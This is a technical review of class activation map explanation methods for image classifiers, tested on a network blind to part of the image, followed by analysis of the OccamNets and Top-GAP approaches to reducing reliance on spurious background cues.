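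Each test image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen zone. For the first set, STACK-MIX, the researchers picked 100 animal classes at random and made one image for each by joining the top 170 pixel rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another, which leaves an obvious seam. For the second set, STACK-GEN, they used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E 3 to make 100 pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, covering the same classes, and cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the unseen zone.

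### What the heatmaps showed

For each enlarged heatmap, Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared values) of the unseen zone by that of the whole map. The table gives the average ratio as a percentage.

| Method | What sets the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Gradient at each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the masked image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
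| Ablation-CAM | Score lost without the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Gradient averaged by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients and higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the highest score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern of variation | 51.7 | 55.8 |

These percentages are easy to misread because the norms of the two parts of a map do not add up to the norm of the whole. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49%, the square root of 24%, and Eigen-CAM did no better. A score of 22.7% means that about 5% of the map's squared intensity lies in the unseen zone. Grad-CAM's error is therefore smaller than it might seem from the table, though still clearly visible in the example pictures.

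The small differences between Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM probably mean little, since the paper gives a spread of 9 to 13 points for each of them on STACK-MIX.

Some of these methods partly avoid highlighting the region the network cannot see. Ablation-CAM gives a weight of zero to any feature map that is active only in the bottom rows of cells, because removing that map leaves the score unchanged. But a feature map that responds to fur or ears will respond to both animals. Its weight comes from the upper animal, and the heatmap then highlights the lower one too. Eigen-CAM cannot avoid the error even partly, because it never uses the layer that contains the wall.

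Opti-CAM's result also reveals a weakness in average drop in confidence, a common test of heatmaps. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had tuned Opti-CAM on this network to achieve a low average drop. But pixels in the unseen zone have no effect on confidence, so a heatmap can keep all of them without increasing the average drop. The deletion test can detect this kind of error, at least in part, because removing those pixels early delays the fall in confidence.

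### A theorem about untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analysed Grad-CAM on a much simpler, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with ReLU, one max-pooling layer and one fully connected layer, whose weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero. The filter values and the remaining weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. They proved that if the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's value, averaged over these draws, is above zero at every cell whose patch of the image is not completely black, including cells in the half that the network cannot use.

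The proof uses the symmetry of the random weights. Grad-CAM's weight for a feature map is an average of numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the weighted sum at any cell is also equally likely to be positive or negative. ReLU then sets the negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive.

A positive average alone is a weak finding, since random noise would also have one after ReLU. The lower bound is more informative. It depends on the brightness of the patch and not on which half of the image the patch comes from, so before training, Grad-CAM treats the seen and unseen halves alike.

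The researchers cite work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, which would make the theorem relevant to trained networks too. The experiment is better evidence for this because it used a trained network with several fully connected layers, a case the theorem does not cover.

### HiResCAM's zero has a cost

HiResCAM had to score zero because it multiplies each cell by its own gradient, and the gradient at every blocked cell is exactly zero. But after enlargement its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the prediction. The band in between, more than a third of the image, can affect it through the receptive fields of the cells above.

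The HiResCAM map correctly leaves the blocked rows of cells blank. The mistake comes from laying the map over the image as if each cell depended only on the pixels beneath it. Someone who took the overlay literally would conclude that the network had ignored the middle of the picture. The test does not penalise this, because it only measures colour in the bottom 54 pixel rows. It therefore also misses any colour that Grad-CAM puts on blocked cells higher up, so it understates Grad-CAM's cell-level error.

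### Which networks have this problem

The error arises when the layers after the feature maps treat locations differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call a single linear layer the dominant design since ResNet, but ResNet has average pooling before that layer. Grad-CAM is therefore exact on ResNet's last feature maps. XGrad-CAM is also exact there, because average pooling makes the gradients within a feature map equal, so any weighted average of them is the same. The other variants are not guaranteed to be exact. For instance, Ablation-CAM's weight also depends on how active the feature map is, and Eigen-CAM still ignores the classification layer.

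In an ImageNet comparison by Zhang and Günther, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM had identical overlap with the annotated objects at all three cut-offs (38.76%, 23.38% and 10.24%), as expected with average pooling. The face-recognition networks in the same study don't use average pooling, and averaging the gradients made the explanations worse. Deletion and insertion tests measured how accurately the network could still match faces. For people wearing glasses, on the largest network, Grad-CAM scored 72.6 for deletion (lower is better) and 77.9 for insertion (higher is better), while an element-wise version of Grad-CAM scored 60.4 and 90.1. This suggests that averaging the gradients also causes problems in networks that people actually use, not only in one built so that it cannot see part of the image.

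It can also return in networks with average pooling if the map comes from an earlier layer. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, point out that an early feature map may respond to both the target and unrelated objects, and a single weight cannot separate them. They tested this on VGG-16 with 2,000 ImageNet pictures, keeping the half of each picture's pixels with the highest heatmap values and blurring the rest. The table shows the average loss of confidence, in per cent, for heatmaps from the fourth, third and second pooling layers.

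| Method | Fourth pooling layer | Third | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
| Score-CAM | 32.6 | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| LayerCAM | 24.3 | 27.3 | 30.8 |

LayerCAM, a method from 2021, holds up best because it weights each cell by its own gradient, after setting negative gradients to zero:

L(i) = Σₖ max(0, gₖ(i)) · Aₖ(i)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues left testing LayerCAM to future work, but its result for the last feature maps follows from its formula. The gradient at a blocked cell is zero, so LayerCAM must leave that cell blank. Like HiResCAM, it would also blank the middle of the image. It would still not be exact, because in the earlier example where HiResCAM gives [12, −6], LayerCAM gives [12, 0], hiding the cell that counted against the class.

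*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) includes LayerCAM in a similar test, called DiFull. The test arranges four photographs in a grid, passes each one separately through the convolutional layers and gives each its own classification head, so no photograph can influence another's score. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, which would expose any method that simply highlights everything typical of the class. Some methods did highlight this disconnected photograph. In DiFull, no pixel of the other three photographs can affect the score, so the test avoids the mismatch between blocked cells and unseen pixels that complicates the masked VGG test.

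### What the newest variants try to fix

Most variants from 2025 and 2026 address other problems. Eshghi and colleagues review Finer-CAM, which explains why one class scored higher than a similar one, and GFR-CAM, which produces several maps to avoid missing secondary objects. ScoreCAM++ rescales activations differently to separate strong ones from weak ones. SSG-CAM smooths second-order gradients and automatically chooses which layers to combine. The review covers 57 papers, but not HiResCAM or the masked-network study.

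*Fusion-CAM* (2026) attributes colour on irrelevant background to noisy gradients and sets the lowest heatmap values to zero to remove it. In the masked network, though, the gradients at the blocked cells are exactly zero, and the colour there comes from applying one weight to the whole feature map. Setting the lowest values to zero would remove that colour only where it is faint.

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADAPT-CAM, which calculates its weights from squared gradients, second derivatives and local contrast, and sets its main parameters separately for each image. Some intermediate steps work cell by cell, but the final map again uses one weight per feature map, so ADAPT-CAM could make the same mistake as Grad-CAM on a network with a wall.

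Its large gains are also on measures that would not reveal the mistake. On 500 ImageNet pictures with DenseNet-121, its average drop was 16.8%, against 38.9% for Grad-CAM++ and 52.8% for Grad-CAM. On the deletion test, where lower is better, the three were close, at 0.089, 0.094 and 0.097. With ResNet-50, even Eigen-CAM matched Grad-CAM on deletion, at 0.088 against 0.093. Eigen-CAM ignores the class, so the deletion test on ordinary photographs may mostly reward finding the main object.

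Zhang and Günther's FAME uses no feature-map weights and is meant to avoid the assumption that a cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. It reuses their method of changing the image step by step, this time to lower the class score instead of a single cell's values. After 500 steps, FAME measures how much each pixel has changed and blurs the result to make the heatmap. When the researchers removed the top-ranked 10% of pixels from ImageNet pictures, FAME scored 0.43 on a measure of how far the network's performance fell, against 0.27 for Grad-CAM. At 50% removed, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, with 2.26 against 2.17. FAME is also slower, taking 2,116 seconds to process 700 pairs of faces, compared with 366 for Grad-CAM.

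FAME should do well on the masked network. Pixels in the unseen zone have no gradient at any step, so FAME would leave them unchanged, and only its final blur could spread colour into the zone. FAME could also highlight the middle band that HiResCAM leaves blank. However, the procedure began as a way to fool networks with tiny changes to an image, and the pixels that lower a score most easily are not necessarily the ones that produced it. Neither Zhang and Günther nor Sahar and colleagues report a test with an unseen zone, and there seem to be no published results on the masked VGG for FAME, ADAPT-CAM or LayerCAM.

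## OccamNets: penalising the cells that carry little evidence

Grad-CAM and its variants explain a classifier that is already trained. A classifier can also be trained to rely on fewer parts of the image. *OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) does this to make classifiers less dependent on spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general, such as the water behind boats.

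Many methods need someone to label the cue in the training images, for instance by recording which boats are on water. That is expensive, and nobody can label a cue they haven't noticed. Shrestha and colleagues instead biased the network towards using as few layers and image locations as each image requires. The name OccamNets refers to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They reason that an ordinary network will use everything that helps in training, such as a digit's colour and background as well as its shape, while a network limited to the minimum can use the shape alone.

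The classifier could also rely on colour alone. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, point out that relying on an easy cue arguably follows Occam's razor. If every chair in the training data is red, checking for red is a simpler rule than any rule about backs and legs.

### Exits and gates

Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, a small network whose layers form four blocks. Shrestha and colleagues attach an exit to each block. Each exit has two small convolutional layers and a third that computes one map per class. Each class's score is the average of its map. These are evidence maps, so each score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the exit's cells.

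Each exit also has a gate, a small network that estimates whether the exit has labelled the image correctly. At test time, an image passes through the blocks in order and leaves at the first exit whose gate outputs at least 0.5. On Biased MNIST, one of the test datasets, 59.8% of images left at the second exit and 13.3% reached the last.

The first exit is used only during training. Its loss on each image is weighted by p³, where p is the probability it gives the right class, so it learns mostly from images it already classifies well and picks up the most obvious cues. Each later exit weights an image by 1.1 − g, where g is the score of the gate before it, so images that an earlier exit can handle count for less. The first exit affects the rest of the network only through these weights, because its gradients stop before they reach the first block.

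### The suppression loss

The preference for few locations comes from a training penalty called the CAM suppression loss. It applies softmax at each cell, as if that cell had to classify the image alone, and compares the cell's probability for the true class with the average over all cells in the image. Cells at or above the average pay nothing. A cell below it pays the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which all classes are equally likely. With C classes and p_c(i) for the probability of class c at cell i, the loss is

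L = Σᵢ Σ_c p_c(i) · ln(C · p_c(i))

where the first sum covers only the cells below the average. A cell's penalty is zero if it favours no class and grows as its preference for any class becomes stronger. The loss enters the training total with a weight of 0.1.

Suppose there are three classes and four cells, which give the true class probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.475, so the first two cells pay nothing. Let the full probabilities be (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) at the third cell and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) at the fourth, with the true class listed first. Their penalties are

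0.3 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 1.5 + 0.2 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.07

0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.7 ln 2.1 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.30

After weighting, the two together add about 0.037 to the training loss.

The penalty on the fourth cell is about four times that on the third because the fourth strongly favours a wrong class. A uniform distribution would give the true class a probability of 1/3, which is more than either cell gives it now. In this example, the penalty therefore raises the true class's probability at both cells and reduces their support for a wrong class.

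The loss doesn't set a size for the map either, so when an object fills most of the picture, most of its cells can stay in the map. Suppose training brings the third and fourth cells to 1/3 and the first cell to 1. The average is then 0.57, and the second cell, at 0.6, still isn't penalised.

A uniform cell adds the same amount to every class's score, so it doesn't affect the predicted label, but it could still show colour in the true class's map. Scores of (0, 0, 0) would leave the cell blank, while scores of (5, 5, 5), which are also uniform, would not. The loss doesn't prevent this because, like softmax, it doesn't change when the same amount is added to every class's score in a cell.

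### Accuracy when the cue stops working

Shrestha and colleagues used three datasets in which cues that hold during training fail in the test.

Each image in Biased MNIST shows a handwritten digit in one part of a grid. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced an earlier version of the dataset. The version for OccamNets has a 5 × 5 grid, images 160 pixels wide, and six cues that go with the digit: its size, its colour, the background texture, the texture's colour, the letters elsewhere in the grid and the letters' colour. Each cue has its usual value for the digit in 95% of the training images, so 95% of the 1s are red and 95% appear with the letter "a". In the test images, the cues are unrelated to the digit.

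Ahmed and colleagues created COCO-on-Places by putting objects cut from one photograph collection onto scenes from another. In training, for example, buses mostly appear in front of balloons. The main test puts objects on backgrounds that appeared in training but were not paired with those objects.

The BAR (Biased Action Recognition) dataset, from *Learning from Failure* (2020), contains photographs of six actions. Each action has a typical setting in the 1,941 training photographs and a different one in the 654 test photographs. For example, climbers are on rock in the training set and on snowy slopes in the test set. Because the dataset is small, Shrestha and colleagues first trained both networks on 100 ImageNet classes.

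The table gives average test accuracy over five runs, in per cent. PGI (predictive group invariance), Ahmed and colleagues' method, trains a network to make similar predictions for images with and without the usual cue, so it needs labels showing which images have the cue. BAR has no such labels, so Shrestha and colleagues guessed the groups from the errors of a briefly trained network.

| Dataset | Standard ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with PGI | OccamNet |
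|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 36.8 | 48.6 | 65.0 |
| COCO-on-Places | 35.6 | 42.7 | 43.4 |
| BAR | 51.3 | 53.6 | 52.6 |

The OccamNet scores 28.2 points higher than the standard network on Biased MNIST and 7.8 points higher on COCO-on-Places, without labels for the cues. It has 8 million parameters and the standard network has 12 million, but its smaller size doesn't explain the gain, because a 12-million-parameter version did slightly better still. Versions built from two other networks, EfficientNet-B2 and MobileNet-v3, also beat the originals on both datasets. The OccamNet seems to lose little accuracy on ordinary images, with a top-5 accuracy of 92.1% on 100 ImageNet classes, against 92.6% for the standard network.

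The 1.3-point gain on BAR is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.9 points for both networks. Accuracy rose from 29.2% to 42.3% for diving but fell from 69.5% to 59.3% for climbing. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) points out that nothing in BAR's training data shows whether the labels refer to the actions or to the places, so BAR is also an odd test of a preference for simplicity.

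The claim that OccamNets work "without labels" also needs qualifying, because Shrestha and colleagues chose their settings for Biased MNIST and COCO-on-Places using validation images from which they had removed the bias. The competing methods had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but someone who doesn't know the cue couldn't build such a validation set and would have to choose the settings without one.

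*Partition-and-Debias* (Li, Vo and Nakayama, 2023) provides the one outside test of OccamNets. It compared them with its own debiasing method and measured 66.9% for OccamNets on Biased MNIST, close to the original result. A standard ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights reached 53.9%, while the same network trained from scratch reached 33.7% in another of the paper's experiments. Ordinary pre-training may therefore close more than half of the gap between a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and an OccamNet.

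### Which part of the design helps

Shrestha and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time. The table sets the results beside the standard network.

| Network | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| One exit at the end | 35.9 | 35.0 |
| Four exits, no suppression loss | 48.2 | 37.1 |
| Full OccamNet | 65.0 | 43.4 |

The suppression loss adds 16.8 points on Biased MNIST and 6.3 on COCO-on-Places when the network has four exits. The single-exit network probably kept this loss too, because Shrestha and colleagues list removing it as a separate experiment and never mention dropping it from the single-exit network. If so, penalising weak cells at the end of an ordinary network achieved nothing, and the loss helps only in combination with the earlier exits. If they did drop it, the effect of the loss on its own is unknown.

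The benefit must come from training with several exits, which shapes the features they all share, rather than from leaving early at test time. Sending every Biased MNIST image to the last exit gives 65.5% accuracy, slightly higher than with the gates. The weights that steer later exits towards hard images matter less. Setting them all to 1 raised accuracy on Biased MNIST to 66.3% and lowered it on COCO-on-Places to 40.8%.

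The single exit may have failed because its cells are too coarse. ResNet-18's layer sizes give every cell at the last exit a receptive field wider than the whole 160-pixel image, so suppressing one cell doesn't stop the others from responding to the same pixels. At the second exit, the feature maps are four times finer in each direction and a cell in one corner can't respond to anything in the opposite corner, so the penalty can remove a particular part of the image from the decision. A network with four exits and the penalty on only one of them would test this explanation, but nobody seems to have run that experiment.

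### Cues beside the object and cues on it

Biased MNIST allows each cue to be checked separately. In a tenth of the test images, a given cue happens to have its usual value for the digit. These images are the majority for that cue because they match most of the training data, and the rest are the minority. A network that ignores the cue should be equally accurate on both groups. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the majority first.

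| Cue | Standard ResNet-18 | OccamNet |
|---|---|---|
| Digit size | 87.2 / 31.3 | 94.6 / 61.7 |
| Digit colour | 78.5 / 32.1 | 96.3 / 61.5 |
| Background texture | 76.1 / 32.4 | 81.6 / 63.1 |
| Texture colour | 41.9 / 36.3 | 66.8 / 64.8 |
| Letters | 46.7 / 35.7 | 64.7 / 65.1 |
| Letter colour | 45.7 / 35.9 | 64.7 / 65.1 |

The OccamNet ignores the letters almost completely. They are in different parts of the grid from the digit, so the network can suppress the cells that respond to the letters and keep those that respond to the digit.

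Digit colour is different because it occupies exactly the same pixels as the shape, so any cell that carries the shape can carry the colour too. A penalty on cells can switch a cell off, but it can't choose between two features inside it. Accuracy is 96.3% when the digit has its usual colour and 61.5% when it doesn't, a gap of 34.8 points, compared with 46.4 for the standard network. A stricter limit on area might even make things worse, because a small patch of the digit is enough to show its colour but not its shape. The same problem affects size, where the gap is 32.9 points. Background texture surrounds the digit, so even a few cells near the digit can pick it up.

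The success with letters also depended on which evidence was strongest. The loss penalises the cells with the least support for the true class, whether or not that support is legitimate. In training, the letter indicates the true class 95% of the time, so a cell that detects it could give that class a high probability. That probability presumably fell below the average because the cells on the digit could use shape, colour and size. If the letters had been the easier cue, the loss could have penalised the cells on the digit instead.

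Spurious cues on the object are common in practice. Li and colleagues assembled face photographs labelled "young" or "old", in which gender and glasses correlated with age during training. Both cues are part of the face, and the OccamNet did worse than a standard ResNet-18, scoring 68.2% against 74.3% when the correlations held in 95% of training images and 61.6% against 67.0% when they held in 99%. It also did worse on chest X-rays from two collections, where the collection correlated with the diagnosis, scoring 52.2% against 56.8%. The face results fit the argument about area, but they don't settle it, because the standard network was pre-trained on ImageNet and the OccamNet may not have been.

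### Whether less depth means fewer spurious cues

The preference for leaving early assumes that extra layers mainly add reliance on irrelevant features. Later researchers disagree about this. *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) supports the assumption with a theorem about the rank of a feature, which is roughly the number of dimensions needed to represent it. Digit shape has a higher rank than colour. According to the theorem, if two features predict the label equally well, the one with the higher rank is less likely to survive through many layers, so deeper networks tend to rely on colour. In an experiment on coloured digits, the digit was easier to decode from the features of a three-layer network than from those of a five-layer one. Both networks are much smaller than ResNet-18, though.

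Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, argue from nearly the opposite premise, that spurious cues are often the simplest features, which the early layers compute first and which then crowd out better ones. Their method attaches a small classifier to an early layer to find what can already be predicted there, then trains the layers below to remove that information. On BAR this reached 65.8% without validation images in which the cue fails and 72.1% with them. Both are well above the OccamNet's 52.6%, although pre-training on more of ImageNet may account for part of the difference.

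Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that neither rule holds for every cue. They trained a ResNet-18 on Biased MNIST and tested how well each cue could be read from each block. Texture was clearest in the first block, while position and size were clearest in the last, so stopping early would help with some cues and hurt with others.

On COCO-on-Places, the OccamNet's gates seem to have learned a spurious cue, treating a familiar background as a sign that an image was easy. When objects appeared on their usual backgrounds, 54.6% of the images left at the second exit, which labelled 94.7% of those correctly. When the backgrounds were familiar but wrong for the object, 39.4% left there, and the exit labelled only 27.5% of those correctly, compared with 40.1% of all the images in that test. When the backgrounds had not appeared in training, 13.1% left at the second exit. These figures come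 from a single run.

### The evidence on the maps

Shrestha and colleagues report accuracy in detail, but their only evidence about the maps is one figure of examples, which shows Grad-CAM heatmaps for standard ResNets beside the OccamNet's own maps. The OccamNet's highlights are generally smaller and include the object, while the ResNet heatmaps spread over more of the background.

Using two different methods matters little here, because Grad-CAM and CAM give the same picture on a standard ResNet. The difference in resolution matters more, because a highlight on a finer grid can look tighter even if the network relies on the same region. Each OccamNet map comes from the exit where the image left the network, and a cell at the second exit covers a sixteenth of the area of a cell at the end of the network.

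The OccamNets paper doesn't report how large the maps were on average, how much they overlapped the objects, or whether deleting the highlighted region lowered the score. *Top-GAP* (Nieradzik et al., 2024) reports the sparsity of its maps for several datasets and networks. *ViG-Bias* (2024) compares Grad-CAM highlights with outlines of the relevant feature and of the spurious one. The biased classifier's highlights overlapped more with the face on photographs where hair colour didn't match the usual gender than on other photographs. A similar comparison on COCO-on-Places would show whether the OccamNet uses less of the background.

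The gain in accuracy is indirect evidence that it does, at least for cues that lie beside the object. The pictures add little evidence, because Tiwari and Shenoy use a method with no penalty on area and show much the same change, from heatmaps that include the background to heatmaps centred on the object. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) also shows CAMs shifting from the background to the bird after debiasing. Debiasing papers as recent as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) cite OccamNets, but there seems to be no published test of whether the suppression loss makes the maps smaller.

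## Top-GAP: letting only the k strongest cells vote

An OccamNet penalises cells that carry less than average evidence for the class, but it has no setting for how large the map should be. Top-GAP has one, the number k. It scores each class by averaging the k highest cells in that class's map and ignoring the rest. Nieradzik et al. designed it for images where a small object determines the class, and expected the limit to make the network rely less on the background.

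Average pooling also counts the cells that lie on the background. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) applied the final layer of ordinary ImageNet classifiers to one cell at a time. In a ResNet-50, at least one cell outside the object's bounding box gave the correct class the highest score in 34.5% of images. Such a cell may contain information about the object through its receptive field, but the figure was still 28.7% when Karjauv covered the object.

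### From 49 cells to 3,136

Limiting the number of cells would be crude on a 7 × 7 grid, so Nieradzik et al. first change the end of the network. They build a feature pyramid by taking the feature maps from the last three or four stages, enlarging the smaller ones to the size of the largest, and adding them together. A final layer turns the result into one evidence map per class. For a 224 × 224-pixel image, each map has 56 × 56 cells, one for every 4 × 4 pixels.

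The network then sorts each class's map from the highest value, M₍₁₎, to the lowest and averages the first k:

score = (1/k) · (M₍₁₎ + M₍₂₎ + … + M₍ₖ₎)

Take a map with nine cells, [9, 6, 1; 3, 1, 0; 0, −1, −1].

| k | Cells in the average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9, 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9, 6, 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 9, 6, 3, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 9 | all | 2 |

The first row is max pooling and the last is average pooling. The two cells that count against the class affect its score only when k is 8 or 9, so a small k discards most negative evidence. Each class has its own ranking of the cells, so "boat" and "car" can get their scores from different parts of the picture.

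Each of these components had appeared in earlier work. *Viraliency* (2017) described max and average pooling as the two extremes of top-k pooling, and *ELoPE* (2019) used top-k pooling to distinguish similar categories. *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combined top-k pooling with an L1 penalty, and *Weakly-supervised High-resolution Segmentation of Mammography Images for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) added maps at several scales. Nieradzik et al. applied much the same combination to standard networks and everyday photographs, and tested whether it reduced reliance on the background.

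### Why the other cells need a penalty

Averaging only the top three cells does not push the other six towards zero. In training, the gradient of the score is 1/k at each selected cell and zero everywhere else, as *Improving Object Detection with Region Similarity Learning* (2017) describes for a similar pooling layer. If the six unselected cells in the example all rose to 2.9, the score would still be 6 and the classification loss would not change, but the map would show colour over the whole picture. In practice, the unselected cells do change during training, because all cells share the same filters.

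Nieradzik et al. therefore add an L1 penalty on all the class maps. Only this penalty acts directly on unselected cells, so they shrink towards zero. For selected cells of the true class, the classification loss counteracts the shrinkage. Ideally the example would end up close to [9, 6, 0; 3, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0]. Adding the same amount to every class's map doesn't change the softmax output, but with the penalty it usually raises the training loss.

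At most k cells contribute to the score, but fewer can. For example, when k = 3, selected cells with values 18, 0 and 0 give the same score and the same penalty as cells with values 9, 6 and 3.

However, Nieradzik et al. turn the selection off to draw the heatmap, and rescale the whole map to run from 0 to 1. The heatmap can therefore show colour in cells outside the top k, which played no direct part in the score. Blanking those cells would give an exact cell-by-cell account of the score.

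The paper also wrongly describes k as a limit on the number of input pixels the network can use. The pyramid includes the deepest feature maps, whose receptive fields in ResNet-18 are wider than the image, so even with k = 1 the score could depend on pixels almost anywhere in the image.

### Accuracy and overlap with the object

Classifiers lose little accuracy with Top-GAP. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 scored 69.7% with it and 69.8% without it, and VGG-11 scored 69.9% with it and 70.4% without it. In ten comparisons on four smaller datasets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.5.

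To see whether the maps covered the object, Nieradzik et al. calculated their IoU with hand-drawn outlines. They used CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, and the COCO images that contain a single object. For comparison, they used Grad-CAM and Recipro-CAM, a gradient-free method, to make maps from unmodified networks. The table gives IoU in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Grad-CAM | Recipro-CAM | Top-GAP |
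|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, EfficientNet-B0 | 30.9 | 24.5 | 34.8 |
| COCO, ConvNeXt-tiny | 10.3 | 26.8 | 36.1 |
| COCO, ResNet-18 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 39.1 |
| CUB, EfficientNet-B0 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 41.4 |
| CUB, ConvNeXt-tiny | 12.5 | 27.9 | 38.9 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 26.8 | 34.0 | 43.5 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 25% comes from ConvNeXt, where Grad-CAM did unusually badly. Compared with the better of the two older methods, Top-GAP gained between 2 and 11 points. The finer grid alone may account for part of that gain. IoU also measures agreement with annotations rather than faithfulness, and Nieradzik et al. warn against treating the outlines as the correct explanation.

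They also trained EfficientNet-B0 to identify wood species from microscope images. In their example, the standard network's heatmap highlights the background fibres, while the Top-GAP map highlights a vessel, the structure that biologists consider important. Accuracy hardly changed, at 68.1% against 67.2% with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the vessels may have been enough to identify the species.

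### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to test how much classifiers rely on the background. They cut birds out of CUB photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

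Nieradzik et al. instead trained their networks to recognise the 200 species in the original CUB photographs, then tested them on the Waterbirds pictures. The training data had no deliberately misleading backgrounds, so this test shows how much a network's accuracy drops when the background changes, but not whether Top-GAP reduces reliance on a cue that predicts the label 95% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard network first and Top-GAP second.

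| Network | CUB | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.0 / 77.0 | 52.1 / 56.4 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 86.2 / 85.4 | 72.2 / 73.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.0 / 68.5 | 46.8 / 52.0 |

Top-GAP improved accuracy on the new backgrounds by 1.5 to 5.2 points, but most of the drop in accuracy remained. ResNet-18 lost about 16 points with Top-GAP and 22 without it. Some of that loss may come from the pasting itself, which can leave unnatural edges around the bird. The choice of network affected accuracy more than Top-GAP did. A standard ConvNeXt scored over 15 points higher than either of the other networks did with Top-GAP.

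The way Nieradzik et al. chose k makes the smaller gains doubtful. They tried values from 64 to 2,048 and reported only the best result for each measure. If the values doubled each time, there were six. If six results differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best would be about 1.3 points above their average. The standard deviations on CUB ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 points, so ConvNeXt's gain of 1.5 points could be luck, but ResNet-18's gain of 5.2 is much harder to explain by luck. The highest accuracy, the best IoU and the best Waterbirds score may also come from three different networks, each with its own k.

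Top-GAP also raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet pictures corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage, from 51.3% to 53.5%. This damage leaves the background in place, so at least some of the benefit is probably a general gain in robustness. A good result on Waterbirds may not carry over to other datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another test of spurious cues.

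### Changing only the bird or only the background

In another test on CUB, Nieradzik et al. changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in whichever direction would most worsen the network's predictions. They did this separately for the bird's pixels and the background's, then subtracted the error rate for the background changes from the error rate for the bird changes. The difference rose from 1.6 to 6.4 points for EfficientNet-B0, from 2.2 to 6.5 for ResNet-18 and from 7.8 to 13.2 for ConvNeXt-tiny.

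Changes to the bird did relatively more harm in the Top-GAP networks, as intended. But the paper doesn't give the two error rates, so changes to the background may still fool the network almost as often as changes to the bird. The standard networks may also be so fragile that both attacks nearly always succeed, which would keep the difference close to zero. When the attack covered the whole picture, a ResNet-18 with a very weak L1 penalty kept only 6% accuracy, compared with 21% with Top-GAP. A network that is harder to fool in general could show a larger difference without relying less on the background. Covering the background completely, as Karjauv did in a related experiment, would be a more direct test.

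Under a stronger attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, Top-GAP kept 51.7% accuracy after 20 attack steps, while a standard network fell to zero. Top-GAP's accuracy was only 31.3% after 50 steps, so the 20-step result overstates its robustness.

### What the ablations separate

Nieradzik et al. compared Top-GAP with an L1 penalty alone on the last feature maps of ResNet-18. The table shows the results on CUB. Map size is the paper's L1 measure, which is lower when less of the map is highlighted.

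| Version | Map size | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone, weight 0.1 | 0.152 | 69 |
| Penalty alone, weight 1 | 0.141 | 63 |
| Top-GAP, k = 128 | 0.057 | 66 |
| Top-GAP, k = 256 | 0.072 | 67 |
| Top-GAP, k = 512 | 0.126 | 68 |
| Top-GAP, k = 1,024 | 0.174 | 69 |
| Top-GAP, k = 2,048 | 0.193 | 68 |

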